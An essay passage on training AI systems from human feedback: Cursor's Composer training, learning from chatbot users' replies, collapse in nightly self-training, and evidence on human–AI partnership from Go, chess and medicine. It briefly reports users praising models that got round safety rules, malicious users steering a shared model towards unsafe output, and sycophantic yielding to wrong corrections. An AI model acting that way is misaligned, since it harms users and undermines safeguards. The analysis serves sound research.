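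The simulated training may also have added new ability. During Composer 2's reinforcement learning, both average performance and the best result from several attempts improved. The Cursor team concludes that the training did more than make the model likelier to produce solutions it could already reach. This is reasonable evidence that the limit Yue and colleagues found in small models is not general, though testing with several attempts is much weaker than testing with hundreds, as Yue and colleagues did.

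Cursor also devoted a far larger share of the computing to this later training than OpenAI had for InstructGPT. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) quotes Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, as saying only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 went into its base model. He was responding to criticism that Cursor had not mentioned Kimi at the launch. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that Cursor put its own share of the computing for Composer 2.5 at 85 per cent.

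People shaped the simulated practice without judging each attempt. Cursor chose the tasks to reflect its users' most common requests. Its engineers also added rewards for style and communication, and penalties for habits such as leaving to-do items unfinished. When the model began writing long passages of reasoning in code comments, they could add a penalty for that too.

Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, with passing tests as a verifiable reward. A single reward for a session with hundreds of steps gives little information about which step was wrong, a problem π∗0.6 also had with a failed espresso. Cursor therefore also used written hints. If Composer called a tool that did not exist, Cursor inserted a list of the available tools just before the error and recorded how this changed the model's probabilities. It then trained the model, at that step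 only, to give similar probabilities without the hint.

### What users got back

Tab's users got fewer interruptions, and Composer's users got an agent whose edits they kept slightly more often. Unlike OpenAI's labellers, these users were not paid for their judgements, and they were trying to write software, not teach a machine. But the improvement went into the tool they were using, often within the same day, so they benefited more directly than Meta's employees could expect to from their recordings.

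These records have since helped train a model meant for more than programming. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* says that the model, which Cursor developed jointly with SpaceX's AI division, was trained partly on trillions of tokens of Cursor data that captured how developers work with code, software tools and agents. Grok 4.5 is also meant for finance, legal work and other office tasks.

SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026 (Cursor, 2026) and renamed the editor Grok Build on 30 November (Engadget, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026). The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reports that engineers had discovered a potential problem in the weeks before SpaceX introduced a personal agent, Grok Bot, that August. The investigation does not establish that any confidential data was misused, but it shows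 why programmers might care who receives their records as well as whether the next suggestion is better.

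## Learning from ordinary conversations with users

Cursor turns a programmer's reaction into a number, but chatbot users often explain in words what was wrong. Suppose a user asks for an email inviting her team to a meeting on Tuesday. The model writes four paragraphs and leaves out the day, and she replies, "shorter, and you missed the date". She has identified two faults without rating anything, and a model can usually correct both in its next answer. The correction normally lasts only as long as the conversation, so researchers are trying to make such corrections permanent by training models on users' replies.

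### How common such replies are

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, looked for feedback in 300 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection from the Chatbot Arena website. After they removed offensive and non-English conversations, 223 remained, and 77 of these contained feedback. They counted 101 cases (the examples in the table are invented):

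| Type of reply | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | "Write a two-line invitation for Tuesday" | 37 |
| Asks for something missing | "Where did you put the date?" | 24 |
| Points out an error and how to fix it | "No, the meeting is on Tuesday" | 18 |
| Points out an error only | "That's wrong" | 13 |
| Praises or thanks | "Great, thanks" | 9 |

Complaints outnumber praise by ten to one, presumably because a complaint gets the user a better answer and thanks get her nothing.

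How often users give feedback depends on why they are chatting. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in about 100 conversations. In those from Chatbot Arena, where people come to test models, 43 of 74 second user messages contained feedback. The figure was 30 of 34 for WildChat, whose users mostly brought everyday tasks and got free access to OpenAI's GPT models in exchange for sharing their conversations.

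Software finds this feedback much less reliably than people do. Don-Yehiya and her co-authors had a language model search the same 223 conversations. It marked 134 passages, of which 58 were right, and missed 43 real cases. In one conversation, a user asked a chatbot how it worked and then whether he could build one on his own computer. The model wrongly treated the second question as a complaint that the first answer was incomplete. The same method marked about 174,000 examples in the full collection, but if it made errors at the same rate there, fewer than half were real.

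Praise can mislead even when the software identifies it correctly. Liu and colleagues found that many of the praised answers in the Chatbot Arena conversations were replies to users who were trying to get round a model's safety rules and encouraged it when it complied. They warn that training a model towards praised answers and away from criticised ones can make it worse. When they also used the content of complaints, the trained model improved on a test of short questions but not on one with longer, more complex tasks.

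AI judges may account for some of the disappointment. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in good answers, for example by swapping a cause with its effect. Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, repaired 78 per cent of these answers when it saw a complaint and 43 per cent when it did not. In the cases that it repaired only with the complaint, a stronger model chose the repaired answer over the faulty one 81 per cent of the time. When the larger Gemini 3 Flash had written both answers, the judge chose the repaired one only 55 per cent of the time. A benchmark that uses such a judge can therefore miss a real improvement.

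### The model rereads its own answer

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid sorting replies into praise and complaints. Their method relies on the model's own ability to do better once it has read the reply:

1. The model answers the conversation so far, $x$, with a text $y$, and the user replies with a message $o$.
2. A program adds $o$ to the original prompt, with a note that this is a future user message and should guide the answer.
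3. With this longer prompt, the same model goes back over its first answer. It writes nothing new, but calculates how probable each word of that answer now is.
4. The program compares these probabilities with the original ones and gives each word a score.
5. Training makes words with positive scores more probable and words with negative scores less probable, using only the original prompt.

Let $p_i$ be the probability of the $i$-th word (strictly, the $i$-th token) under the original prompt, given the words before it, and let $q_i$ be its probability once the prompt includes the reply. The word's score is:

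$$A_i = \log \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

In the meeting example, the numbers might be:

| Word in the first answer | Probability before the reply | Probability after it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "hope", in "I hope this finds you well" | 0.40 | 0.05 | −2.08 |
| "soon", in "we will meet soon" | 0.20 | 0.02 | −2.30 |
| "Room", in "in Room 4" | 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.18 |

The score replaces "reward minus baseline" in the policy gradient. A thumbs-down would penalize the whole email, including the correct room number, whereas with this score nearly all of the penalty falls on the padding and the vague date.

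Averaged over the words the model might have chosen at each point, this update is the same as one that reduces the following loss:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i}) \,\|\, \bar\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, o, y_{<i})\right)$$

Here $y_{<i}$ stands for the words before the $i$-th, and the bar means that training holds the second set of probabilities fixed during each update. The model learns to respond from the start as it would have responded after seeing the user's complaint. Cursor used hints in much the same way to train Composer 2.5, but it supplied the hints itself, whereas here they come from users.

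If a user's next message is unrelated to the model's answer, the scores should be close to zero. In one of the researchers' examples, a user asked for an email and then for 27 times 4, and the second request barely changed the probabilities of the email's words. Some changes of subject produced slightly positive scores, as if moving on were a sign of mild approval.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that, under idealised assumptions, the method maximises a hidden reward that reflects what the user wants. One assumption is that the model treats the user's reply as evidence about which answer came before it. This fits complaints badly, because users are more likely to reply "Shorter" to a long answer than to a short one, and a model that used replies this way would make long answers more probable. The method works in practice because, with the added note, the model is instructed to use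 the reply as guidance, so the experiments support the method better than the proof does.

### What 14,000 conversations changed

The main experiments used WildFeedback, which consists of about 3 per cent of WildChat's conversations, selected because they show signs of feedback. The 14,000 conversations with a usable reply gave about 50,000 examples. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the answers, rather than the models being trained, so the data was off-policy and the method became an approximation.

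| Model and data | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Hard prompts, mostly maths and code | Creative writing | Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, selected | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, selected | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, random WildChat | 49.3 → 50.7 | 83.9 → 84.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 | 13.7 → 14.0 | 62.5 → 62.4 |
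| Olmo3-7B after imitation, selected | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B after DPO, selected | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

Most of the gains are small, and the results table has no error ranges, so changes of a few tenths of a point may be noise. Few scores fell, apart from the smaller Qwen model's score on hard prompts and a slight drop on the same test after training on random conversations. Qwen3-8B's scores for truthfulness and common sense barely changed.

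The models did not improve by copying GPT's answers. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to imitate those answers, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9. A stricter control would shuffle users' replies between conversations to check whether each model was learning from what users had written about its particular answer.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result when they ran the same method for comparison with their own in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, using a different selection of WildChat conversations. Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval score fell from 44.5 to 41.8 and its IFEval score from 82.6 to 79.8. This suggests that the gains depend heavily on the choice of conversations and the details of training. It doesn't refute the original result, because they trained a small set of added parameters, and researchers tend to tune a rival's method less carefully than their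 own.

This kind of training mostly brings out abilities the model already has. The model is trained to match what it would do if it had the user's reply as a hint. It can therefore learn to leave out padding without being asked, but not to solve a problem that it still couldn't solve after the user complained. The exception is new information in the user's reply, such as a corrected fact.

### One user's taste and everyone's default

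Some feedback applies only to the user who gives it. A user who asks for a pasta recipe may add that it should be vegan. That helps the model answer her, but a model that learned it as a general rule would give vegan recipes to people who didn't want them. In the 2026 study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, an AI filter judged that only 47.9 per cent of real feedback should apply to every user with the same request. A human reviewer agreed with 86 per cent of a sample of the filter's decisions.

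Li and colleagues divide each reply into separate points and sort them by their relation to the original request. Let $V(x)$ be the set of all fully valid answers to the request $x$, and $V(x;c)$ those that also satisfy the point $c$:

- A point is a Fix if $V(x;c) = V(x)$, because every valid answer already has to satisfy it. The user asked for an invitation to a meeting on Tuesday, so "you missed the date" is a Fix.
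- It is a Spec if only some valid answers satisfy it. She had set no limit on length, so "shorter" is a Spec.
- Anything else is Null, such as a new request or a remark too vague to act on.

Li and colleagues then train two sets of added parameters. The "Generalist" learns only from Fixes, using a version of the hindsight method and a penalty for drifting from the original model. The "Specialist" learns from Specs. It reads the request and the Generalist's draft, and either leaves the draft alone or suggests a change, which the Generalist makes. On instruction-following tests, the Specialist suggested changes to about one draft in seven.

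When Qwen3-8B was trained on real conversations, only 19 per cent of the points were Fixes, while 43 per cent were Specs and 38 per cent Null. Its AlpacaEval score rose from 44.5 to 47.7 and its IFEval score from 82.6 to 86.4, with almost no change in knowledge. When the researchers sent Specs to the Generalist too, nearly all the gain disappeared, with scores of only 44.6 and 82.9. This is good evidence that treating optional wishes as defaults does harm. Ministral3-14B also lost much of its gain, but a smaller share than Qwen3-8B.

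The sorting is imperfect. An independent AI judge agreed with 83 to 85 per cent of the labels on real conversations. The Specialist also has no information about who is asking, so it can learn that busy managers like short emails but not that a particular user does.

Training a separate copy of the model for each user keeps one user's tastes from affecting the answers others get. Kleine Buening and colleagues tried this with simulated users. After 50 replies from a user who liked short, casual answers, an AI judge with the same tastes preferred the adapted Qwen3-4B to the original more than 85 per cent of the time. When the user's taste reversed after 250 replies, the model's style reversed too. Real users are less consistent than simulated ones, and their replies are less informative. Li and colleagues had an AI annotator check whether a user's first reply was relevant, specific and practical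 enough to learn from. It passed 97 per cent of simulated replies and 50 per cent of real ones.

### When nightly learning turns into decay

All the training on real conversations described so far used stored logs. A model that keeps learning after release also learns from answers shaped by its earlier training, so mistakes can build up. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) simulated this in 127 runs lasting from six days to a year. Very small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, attempted 30 tasks a day and trained each night on the attempts a judge had accepted.

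Most of the simulations took place in WebShop, an artificial online shop, where the model started with a score of about 13 out of 100:

| Who decided what to learn from | Day 14 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's own scoring | 63 | 62 on day 60 |
| The model itself, after hearing the user | 15, after a peak of 52 | 5 after a year |
| A separate model reading users' reactions | 55 and 57 in two runs; 0 to 3 in three | Not continued |
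| An improved version of that reader | 53 to 60 in four runs; 0 in one | 9 to 22 on day 60 in the four; 0 in the other |

Polite reactions to failed attempts caused the collapses. A simulated shopper whose order had failed thanked the model warmly for trying and said she would leave it for now. The reader classified this as success, so the model trained on a failed attempt. One to three such examples on the first night were enough to ruin a run. The improved reader first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result. It misclassified users giving up or complaining politely as success 1.0 per cent of the time, down from 15.8 per cent.

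Its caution left the model with about two lessons a day, compared with 20 or more from the shop's own scoring. The four surviving runs then declined, although at most a tenth of their lessons were failures. Kongsilp doesn't know why, and proposes limiting the shop's scoring to two lessons a day to test whether having so few lessons caused the decline.

Reading users' reactions correctly was still not enough when users couldn't see the result. In $\tau^2$-bench, a customer-service simulation, customers can't see the company's database, and they sincerely thanked the model for cancellations it had never made. Eighty per cent of the conversations that the reader accepted were failures. The larger model's success rate fell from 23 to 4 per cent in 30 days. When it learned only from verified successes, the rate still fell to 13 per cent, possibly because about three-quarters of those successes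 came from airline tasks and the model's other skills faded.

Across 97 two-week runs in the shop, those with a larger share of failures among their lessons ended with lower scores (rank correlation −0.81). Part of this correlation arises because a collapsed model produces only failures. The first night is a fairer test because every run starts at about the same level. Of the 20 runs that used a reader, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those ended at 3 or below. The other 13 all ended at 28 or above, except one that never accepted a lesson.

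So in these simulations, learning lasted only when the judge filtered out failures, passed along plenty of successes, and relied on someone who could see the result. The shop simulation also tested a very simple skill. The model bought something in 19 per cent of tasks before training and in 99 per cent after learning from the shop's scoring, but its purchases matched the requests no better. Larger models learning subtler skills may behave differently.

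### Users who are wrong or mean harm

Users can also be confidently wrong. If a user insists that a correct date is wrong, a model that gives in easily will assign that date a lower probability after reading her reply, and the hindsight method will then train it to assign a lower probability even without the reply. Newer models may resist such pressure better than Claude 1.3 did, but the method still depends on the model accepting corrections only when they are right.

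Kleine Buening and colleagues concede that their method cannot distinguish well-meaning users from malicious ones. A malicious user could repeatedly reply to the same kind of answer to push a shared model towards unsafe behaviour. They suggest adding principles to the hindsight prompt so that the model judges the reply before using it, but they did not test this. Sorting replies into Fix, Spec and Null doesn't solve the problem. If someone asks for instructions for a poison and complains that a quantity is missing, the complaint is a Fix by definition, because a complete answer would include the quantity. A developer would have to exclude harmful requests before sorting the replies.

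For honest mistakes, Kongsilp recommends learning from a user's verdict only where the user could check the result, and adding verified outcomes where they exist. The customer-service runs support the first recommendation, but the second calls for caution because learning from verified outcomes alone also lowered the overall score in those runs.

### Private details and permission

People tell chatbots about their health, families and employers, and a model trained on these conversations could repeat a detail to someone else. The hindsight method adjusts only words from the model's own answers, but an answer often repeats what the user typed. The March, August and November studies measured how well the models performed, not whether they leaked personal details. Kongsilp proposes training a small model on the user's own device, which would at least keep the conversations and what the model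 learned from them with the user. His simulations used invented users and ran on rented cloud processors, so they don't test that protection.

WildChat's users agreed to share their conversations in exchange for free access. With a commercial chatbot, permission to train on conversations depends on the provider's terms and the default setting. If the default allows training, the company can also use the conversations of users who never open the settings page.

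Permission to train on conversations doesn't show that a company has done so, or for which model. To know that, outsiders need an account of the training, such as OpenAI's description of using users' ratings in GPT-4o or Cursor's of using live sessions in Composer. The research on conversations used open models and either public or simulated data, so it shows what a provider could do with its users' replies. Kleine Buening and colleagues write that what users reveal in their replies typically goes unused, but they offer no evidence from any provider.

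## The claim that people and machines share intelligence

A chatbot that learned from its users' corrections and then helped them better would be closer to a partner than a tool. People predicted such partnerships long before computers could learn from conversation. Some researchers now make a more ambitious prediction, that the next great advance in intelligence will come from very large numbers of people and machines working together.

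### Licklider's fig tree

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) compared the partnership he hoped for to the one between a fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The tree cannot reproduce without the insect, and the insect's larvae live and feed inside the tree. He expected people and computers to become just as dependent on each other, and to think together in ways that neither could alone.

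In 1957 J. C. R. Licklider tracked his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting ready to think. He once spent several hours converting the results of six experiments into a comparable form, then needed only a few seconds to learn what he wanted to know. From this record of one person's work, he concluded that computers should do the searching, calculating and plotting, and that people should set the goals, ask the questions, judge the results and deal with very unusual events.

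Licklider didn't count every combination of person and machine as symbiosis. In some automated systems, he wrote, the remaining operators did mainly what engineers had failed to automate, and were there "more to help than to be helped".

He also thought that the partnership might be only a stage, and conceded that in the distant future machines would probably outdo the human brain at most kinds of thinking. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. He reckoned this left five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500.

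His list of the computer's jobs did not include learning from the person's behaviour. That is what the modern claim adds.

### A society instead of a single mind

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, make a much bolder claim than Licklider did. All three belong to a Google research team. They think it almost certainly wrong to expect one machine to improve itself until it far surpasses everyone, and their argument for an alternative runs roughly like this:

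1. Intelligence is a property of groups more than of individuals.
2. Earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of joining minds together, such as larger primate groups, language, writing and bureaucracy.
3. Language models learn from the written record of human communication, so they carry this social intelligence into machines.
4. Reasoning models do better when they write out a debate between several points of view.
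5. The next leap will therefore come from billions of people and even more AI agents working together in changing combinations.

Only the fourth step rests on experiments with AI. In a study by Evans, Agüera y Arcas and others, the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B produced exchanges between different viewpoints, in which claims were questioned and checked. The researchers prompted and amplified these exchanges to test their effect, and concluded that they account for the models' advantage on hard problems. Base models rewarded only for accuracy also began to produce more of these exchanges.

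Evans and colleagues describe the debates as spontaneous, but DeepSeek had trained R1 on several thousand examples of reasoning in a conversational style before rewarding it for right answers. The base models trained only for accuracy are better evidence that debates arise spontaneously. It is also hard to be sure that the debate itself improves the answers, because a change of style can draw out ability for other reasons. Just making Olmo-3-7B begin its answers with "Okay" nearly doubled its score in mathematics. A single network also writes every part of the conversation, so the experiments don't show that a person would improve it by joining in.

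The historical step is an analogy, though research supports each example. Evans and colleagues describe a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the system did for the economy as a whole, and they say the system was more intelligent than he was. That seems a fair description of bureaucracy, but a handful of past cases can't establish that every future leap will be of the same kind. The cases may not be purely social either. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), including Evans, argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that writing and markets would be useless without people who can each perceive the world, revise their beliefs and form new goals.

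AlphaGo Zero is a difficult case for the argument because it surpassed every human player by practising against itself. Evans and colleagues could reply that playing an opponent is a form of interaction, and that Go is a closed game in which a program can score itself. This reply is partly convincing, but it makes the claim depend on how much of the world is like Go in these respects.

The last step of the argument is probably the weakest. Even if intelligence is social and the next leap will come from a new kind of society, that society could be made up entirely of AI agents. Evans and colleagues say that people will remain part of the system, but they also expect most of the minds in it to be non-biological, and they need a separate reason to think that people will go on contributing.

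Nobody can test a prediction about trillions of agents yet. But if people and machines already share intelligence, machines should be learning from people, people should be learning from machines, and the two together should do better than either alone. Machines do learn from people. AlphaGo learned from amateurs' moves, π∗0.6 from its operators' movements, InstructGPT from ranked answers, and Cursor's Tab from accepted and rejected suggestions. Showing that people learn from machines, and that the two do better together, requires a different kind of evidence.

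### What Go players learned

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021, a period that includes AlphaGo's victory in 2016. For each move, a superhuman program called KataGo simulated 10,000 patterns of play. The researchers compared the player's chance of winning after the actual move with the chance after the program's choice.

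The quality of play had barely changed in 66 years, but it rose sharply after the first superhuman programs appeared in 2016 and 2017. Players also began to make what the researchers called the novel move, the first in a game to produce a sequence never seen in any earlier game, sooner than before.

They then fitted a formula for the quality of a move, $Q$:

$$Q = 0.60A - 0.61N + 0.52AN + \text{controls}$$

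Here $A$ is 1 for moves made after superhuman programs arrived and 0 for earlier ones, while $N$ is 1 for the novel move and 0 for any other. The controls allow for differences between players and between stages of the game. Taking an ordinary move before the programs as zero, the formula gives:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel move | −0.61 | 0.50 | +1.11 |
| Any other move | 0 | 0.60 | +0.60 |

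Novel moves used to be weaker than others, and the programs' arrival removed most of that disadvantage. Shin and colleagues suggest that this willingness to explore helped improve human play, but the table offers only limited support. They studied the first 60 moves of each game, and by their definition only one of those is novel. The extra improvement in novel moves therefore adds only about 0.01 to an average rise of about 0.6. A good novel move might also lead to positions that are easier to play well, but the formula doesn't measure that.

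The players' improvement went beyond memorising the programs' moves. About 60 per cent of their moves differed from KataGo's choice, and those moves improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although by move 21 about 99 per cent of games have reached a sequence that nobody has played before. Players also responded better when an opponent departed from the program's preferred line, which is when a memorised sequence stops being useful.

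A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, such as better training in general. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that helps rule them out. Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while players with access did. The article also reports that younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

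People did copy the machines to some extent. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that human moves have agreed with those of such programs much more often since 2017, when one became available to the public. In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) studied 118,348 games going back to 1600 and found only a modest and short-lived effect on how games begin. The results are compatible, because Beheim looked at the very first moves, and a player can start in the usual corner and still play the next 50 moves better than her teachers did.

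### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knew

Go players worked out for themselves what the programs' moves meant. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to extract ideas from a program and teach them to people directly. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, so nothing it learned beyond the rules came from human games.

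When AlphaZero searches for a move, it finds one line of play that it prefers and others that it rejects. At each position, its network represents the board as a list of numbers. Schut and colleagues looked for a short set of weights, $v$, that would give the preferred line a higher total than a rejected one:

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v^{\top} z_t^{+} \ge v^{\top} z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every step } t$$

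The numbers for the preferred line are $z_t^{+}$ and those for the rejected line are $z_t^{-}$. The first part keeps the weights as few and as small as possible. A list of zeros would satisfy the condition as written, so in practice the method needs some gap between the two totals. Each set of weights that meets the condition is a candidate "concept", something that AlphaZero's plan increases and the alternatives don't. The researchers also reversed the inequality to search for concepts that a plan avoids.

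To test whether the candidate concepts were useful for teaching, the researchers trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions illustrating each one. This eliminated 97.6 per cent of them. The researchers discarded 27.1 per cent of the rest because they did not distinguish AlphaZero's games clearly enough from human ones.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on 13 of the surviving concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and tried a new set based on the same concepts. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. The largest individual improvement was from none of 12 to five of 12, and the smallest was from six of 16 to seven of 15. Results improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

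One idea was to place a bishop where it provokes a small pawn move, then retreat it. The pawn move weakens the black king's position enough for White to give up the queen a few moves later. The grandmaster had chosen the natural developing move instead.

Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, which is a fair description of an experiment with four people. The lesson may have taught the grandmasters to look for strange moves in general, and no comparison group studied ordinary puzzles to test this. An answer also counted as "correct" only if it matched AlphaZero's choice. Still, the four were among the strongest players alive and already searched for unusual ideas as part of their work, and all of them improved. A team of researchers had to turn the program's knowledge into a lesson, so the experiment is better evidence that people can learn from machines than that they ordinarily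 do.

### Skills that fade, and styles that converge

A person who works with a machine every day may learn less, or even get worse. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, a bowel examination in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics have introduced AI that highlights suspicious areas during the examination. Researchers compared how often doctors found at least one adenoma in examinations without AI, before and after they had begun using it in others. The rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, HMP Global Learning Network reports. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be small or very large.

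Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, suspected that doctors had come to rely too much on the AI, according to Fortune (2025). The study was observational, however, and something else may have changed at the clinics. For example, the patients whom doctors examined without AI may have differed from earlier ones. The researchers' analysis allowed for age and sex but could not allow for every difference. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, advises caution about blaming AI alone. Another colonoscopy study offers evidence on the other side, and *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on that study, calls its results reassuring.

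The contrast with Go may come from how people use the machine. A Go player studies with a program at home but has to play without it, so she has a strong reason to understand its moves. A doctor using AI gets the answer during the examination and can do the job well without learning to find adenomas herself. If this explanation is right, whether people learn from a machine depends heavily on whether they still have to perform without it.

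Another worry is that people who learn from the same machine will become more alike. Farrell and colleagues point out that language models are most accurate about what is common in their training data and least accurate about what is rare. If thousands of applicants ask a model for a cover letter, the results may well resemble one another more than letters the applicants wrote themselves. But Farrell and colleagues also see ways to use models to increase variety, for instance by having models with different perspectives debate each other. The evidence from Go is ambiguous. Beheim reports that variety in opening moves has declined recently, but many small groups of players have also merged into a few large ones, which could reduce variety even without AI.

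### Are two heads better than the better one?

Most people would judge a partnership by its results. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of more than 100 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two working together. They measured differences with Hedges' $g$, which is approximately:

$$g \approx \frac{\text{average score of the pair} - \text{average score of the comparison}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}$$

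Suppose people score 60 on a test, an AI system scores 70, and a person and the AI working together score 66, with a standard deviation of 10. The pair does 0.6 standard deviations better than the person alone and 0.4 worse than the AI alone. A company that compares the pair only with unaided staff will call it a success, although the AI alone would have got better results.

That is close to what the experiments found on average. Pairs of people and AI did better than people alone ($g$ = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone ($g$ = −0.23, confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Combining the two brought a gain where people were better than the AI and a loss where the AI was better.

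Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026, the same researchers published an update restricted to generative AI, which covers systems that produce text, images or code. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, report on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis:

| Comparison | Earlier analysis | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pair compared with the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
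| Pair compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The confidence interval for −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) overlaps with the earlier one, so these figures don't show that partnerships are getting worse, though they suggest that better AI has not solved the problem.

AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers for the update with little human checking, which is an unusual weakness. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage. The second comparison also uses only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. The analysis probably includes few experiments with the newest models, because it covers only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear.

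Comparing the pair with the better of the two also slightly disadvantages the pair. If a person and an AI system are equally good, one will usually score higher by luck, and the pair is then compared with that higher score. With 50 independent scores on each side, this would lower the pair's relative score by about 0.08 on average, which is too little to explain a gap of 0.35.

Even a capable person can make an accurate AI system's results worse by overruling it. Suppose the system gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no decisions right, and the person overrules it 20 times. If she can't tell which of its answers are wrong, about 18 of those 20 will have been right. She makes 18 right answers wrong and corrects two, so the pair gets 74 right. To improve on the AI, more than half of the answers she overrules have to be wrong. Licklider wanted people to judge the computer's contributions, but this is difficult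 when the computer is usually better than the person judging it, and training can make it harder. In an earlier experiment, people accepted far more of a model's wrong answers after RLHF.

Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI divided the work, for instance by handling different sub-tasks, than when both worked on the same decision. People also gained more, compared with working alone, when the AI explained its output. These are only correlations across very different experiments, but dividing the work makes sense because each side can do what it does best and a person has fewer chances to overrule a correct answer.

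The results varied enormously between experiments, so an average is a poor guide to any particular job. A hospital may not know in advance whether its doctors or its software will do better, and it may need a person who can take responsibility either way. The experiments also generally tested people with an AI system on a set task, whereas Evans and colleagues have in mind whole institutions that develop over years.

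Even so, the evidence fits Licklider's view that the partnership is a temporary stage better than it fits the idea that combining people and machines is itself the source of greater intelligence. Working with a machine tends to help people with tasks they do better than the machine. When the machine is clearly better, involving a person tends to make the results worse, unless the person does a different part of the work.

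### Other people's knowledge

Farrell and colleagues would question whether there are two intelligences to combine. They see a large model as a cultural and social technology, like writing, print, markets or bureaucracy, which lets people use information that others have gathered, and they consider it a mistake to regard it as an intelligent agent. A market price compresses a vast amount of knowledge about production into one number, which a buyer can act on without knowing the details. A language model does something similar for written culture. Someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter draws on the work of thousands of earlier applicants, millions of other letter writers and the workers who rated the model's answers.

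Two of them, Farrell and Shalizi, develop the point in a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They write that a language model creates a social relation between its users and the people who wrote the text it learned from, while giving users the illusion that they are dealing only with a machine.

This account explains a lot about base models and about InstructGPT, whose labellers mainly taught it to present what it had already learned from other people's writing. On this reading, people share intelligence with one another through the machine, rather than with the machine itself.

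Farrell and colleagues' description explains AlphaZero much less well. The grandmasters' new ideas did not come from people, so the program could not have been passing them on. Several of the other systems also learned from the results of their own actions. π∗0.6 folded shirts faster after practising alone, and Composer improved by attempting simulated programming tasks. Farrell and colleagues make an exception for robotics and say future systems might differ, but they wrote before much of this work appeared. Their description seems right about where most of a language model's knowledge comes from, but less complete about what later training adds.

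Evans is an author on both papers, which are hard to reconcile. The 2025 paper warns against treating models as agents, while the 2026 paper describes them as socially intelligent minds that will make up most of the next society. Both papers say that models draw their abilities from human culture, but they differ on whether a model becomes a participant in that culture or remains a very elaborate library.

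### Data as labour

If a model's ability comes from other people, one question is what those people are owed. Farrell and colleagues describe an old conflict between those who produce information and those who distribute it. Writers and publishers need each other, but each wants to pay the other as little as possible. Large models sharpen this conflict because they can use nearly everyone's work at once and are owned by a few companies.

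The computer scientist Jaron Lanier and others go further and regard the people who supply data as unpaid workers, an idea known as "data as labour". On this view, a Meta employee whose keystrokes trained an agent would have done two jobs for one salary. So would a programmer who improved Cursor's model by rejecting its suggestions while writing her own software. OpenAI paid its labellers to rank answers, and it is not obvious why customers who make the same kind of judgement should go unpaid.

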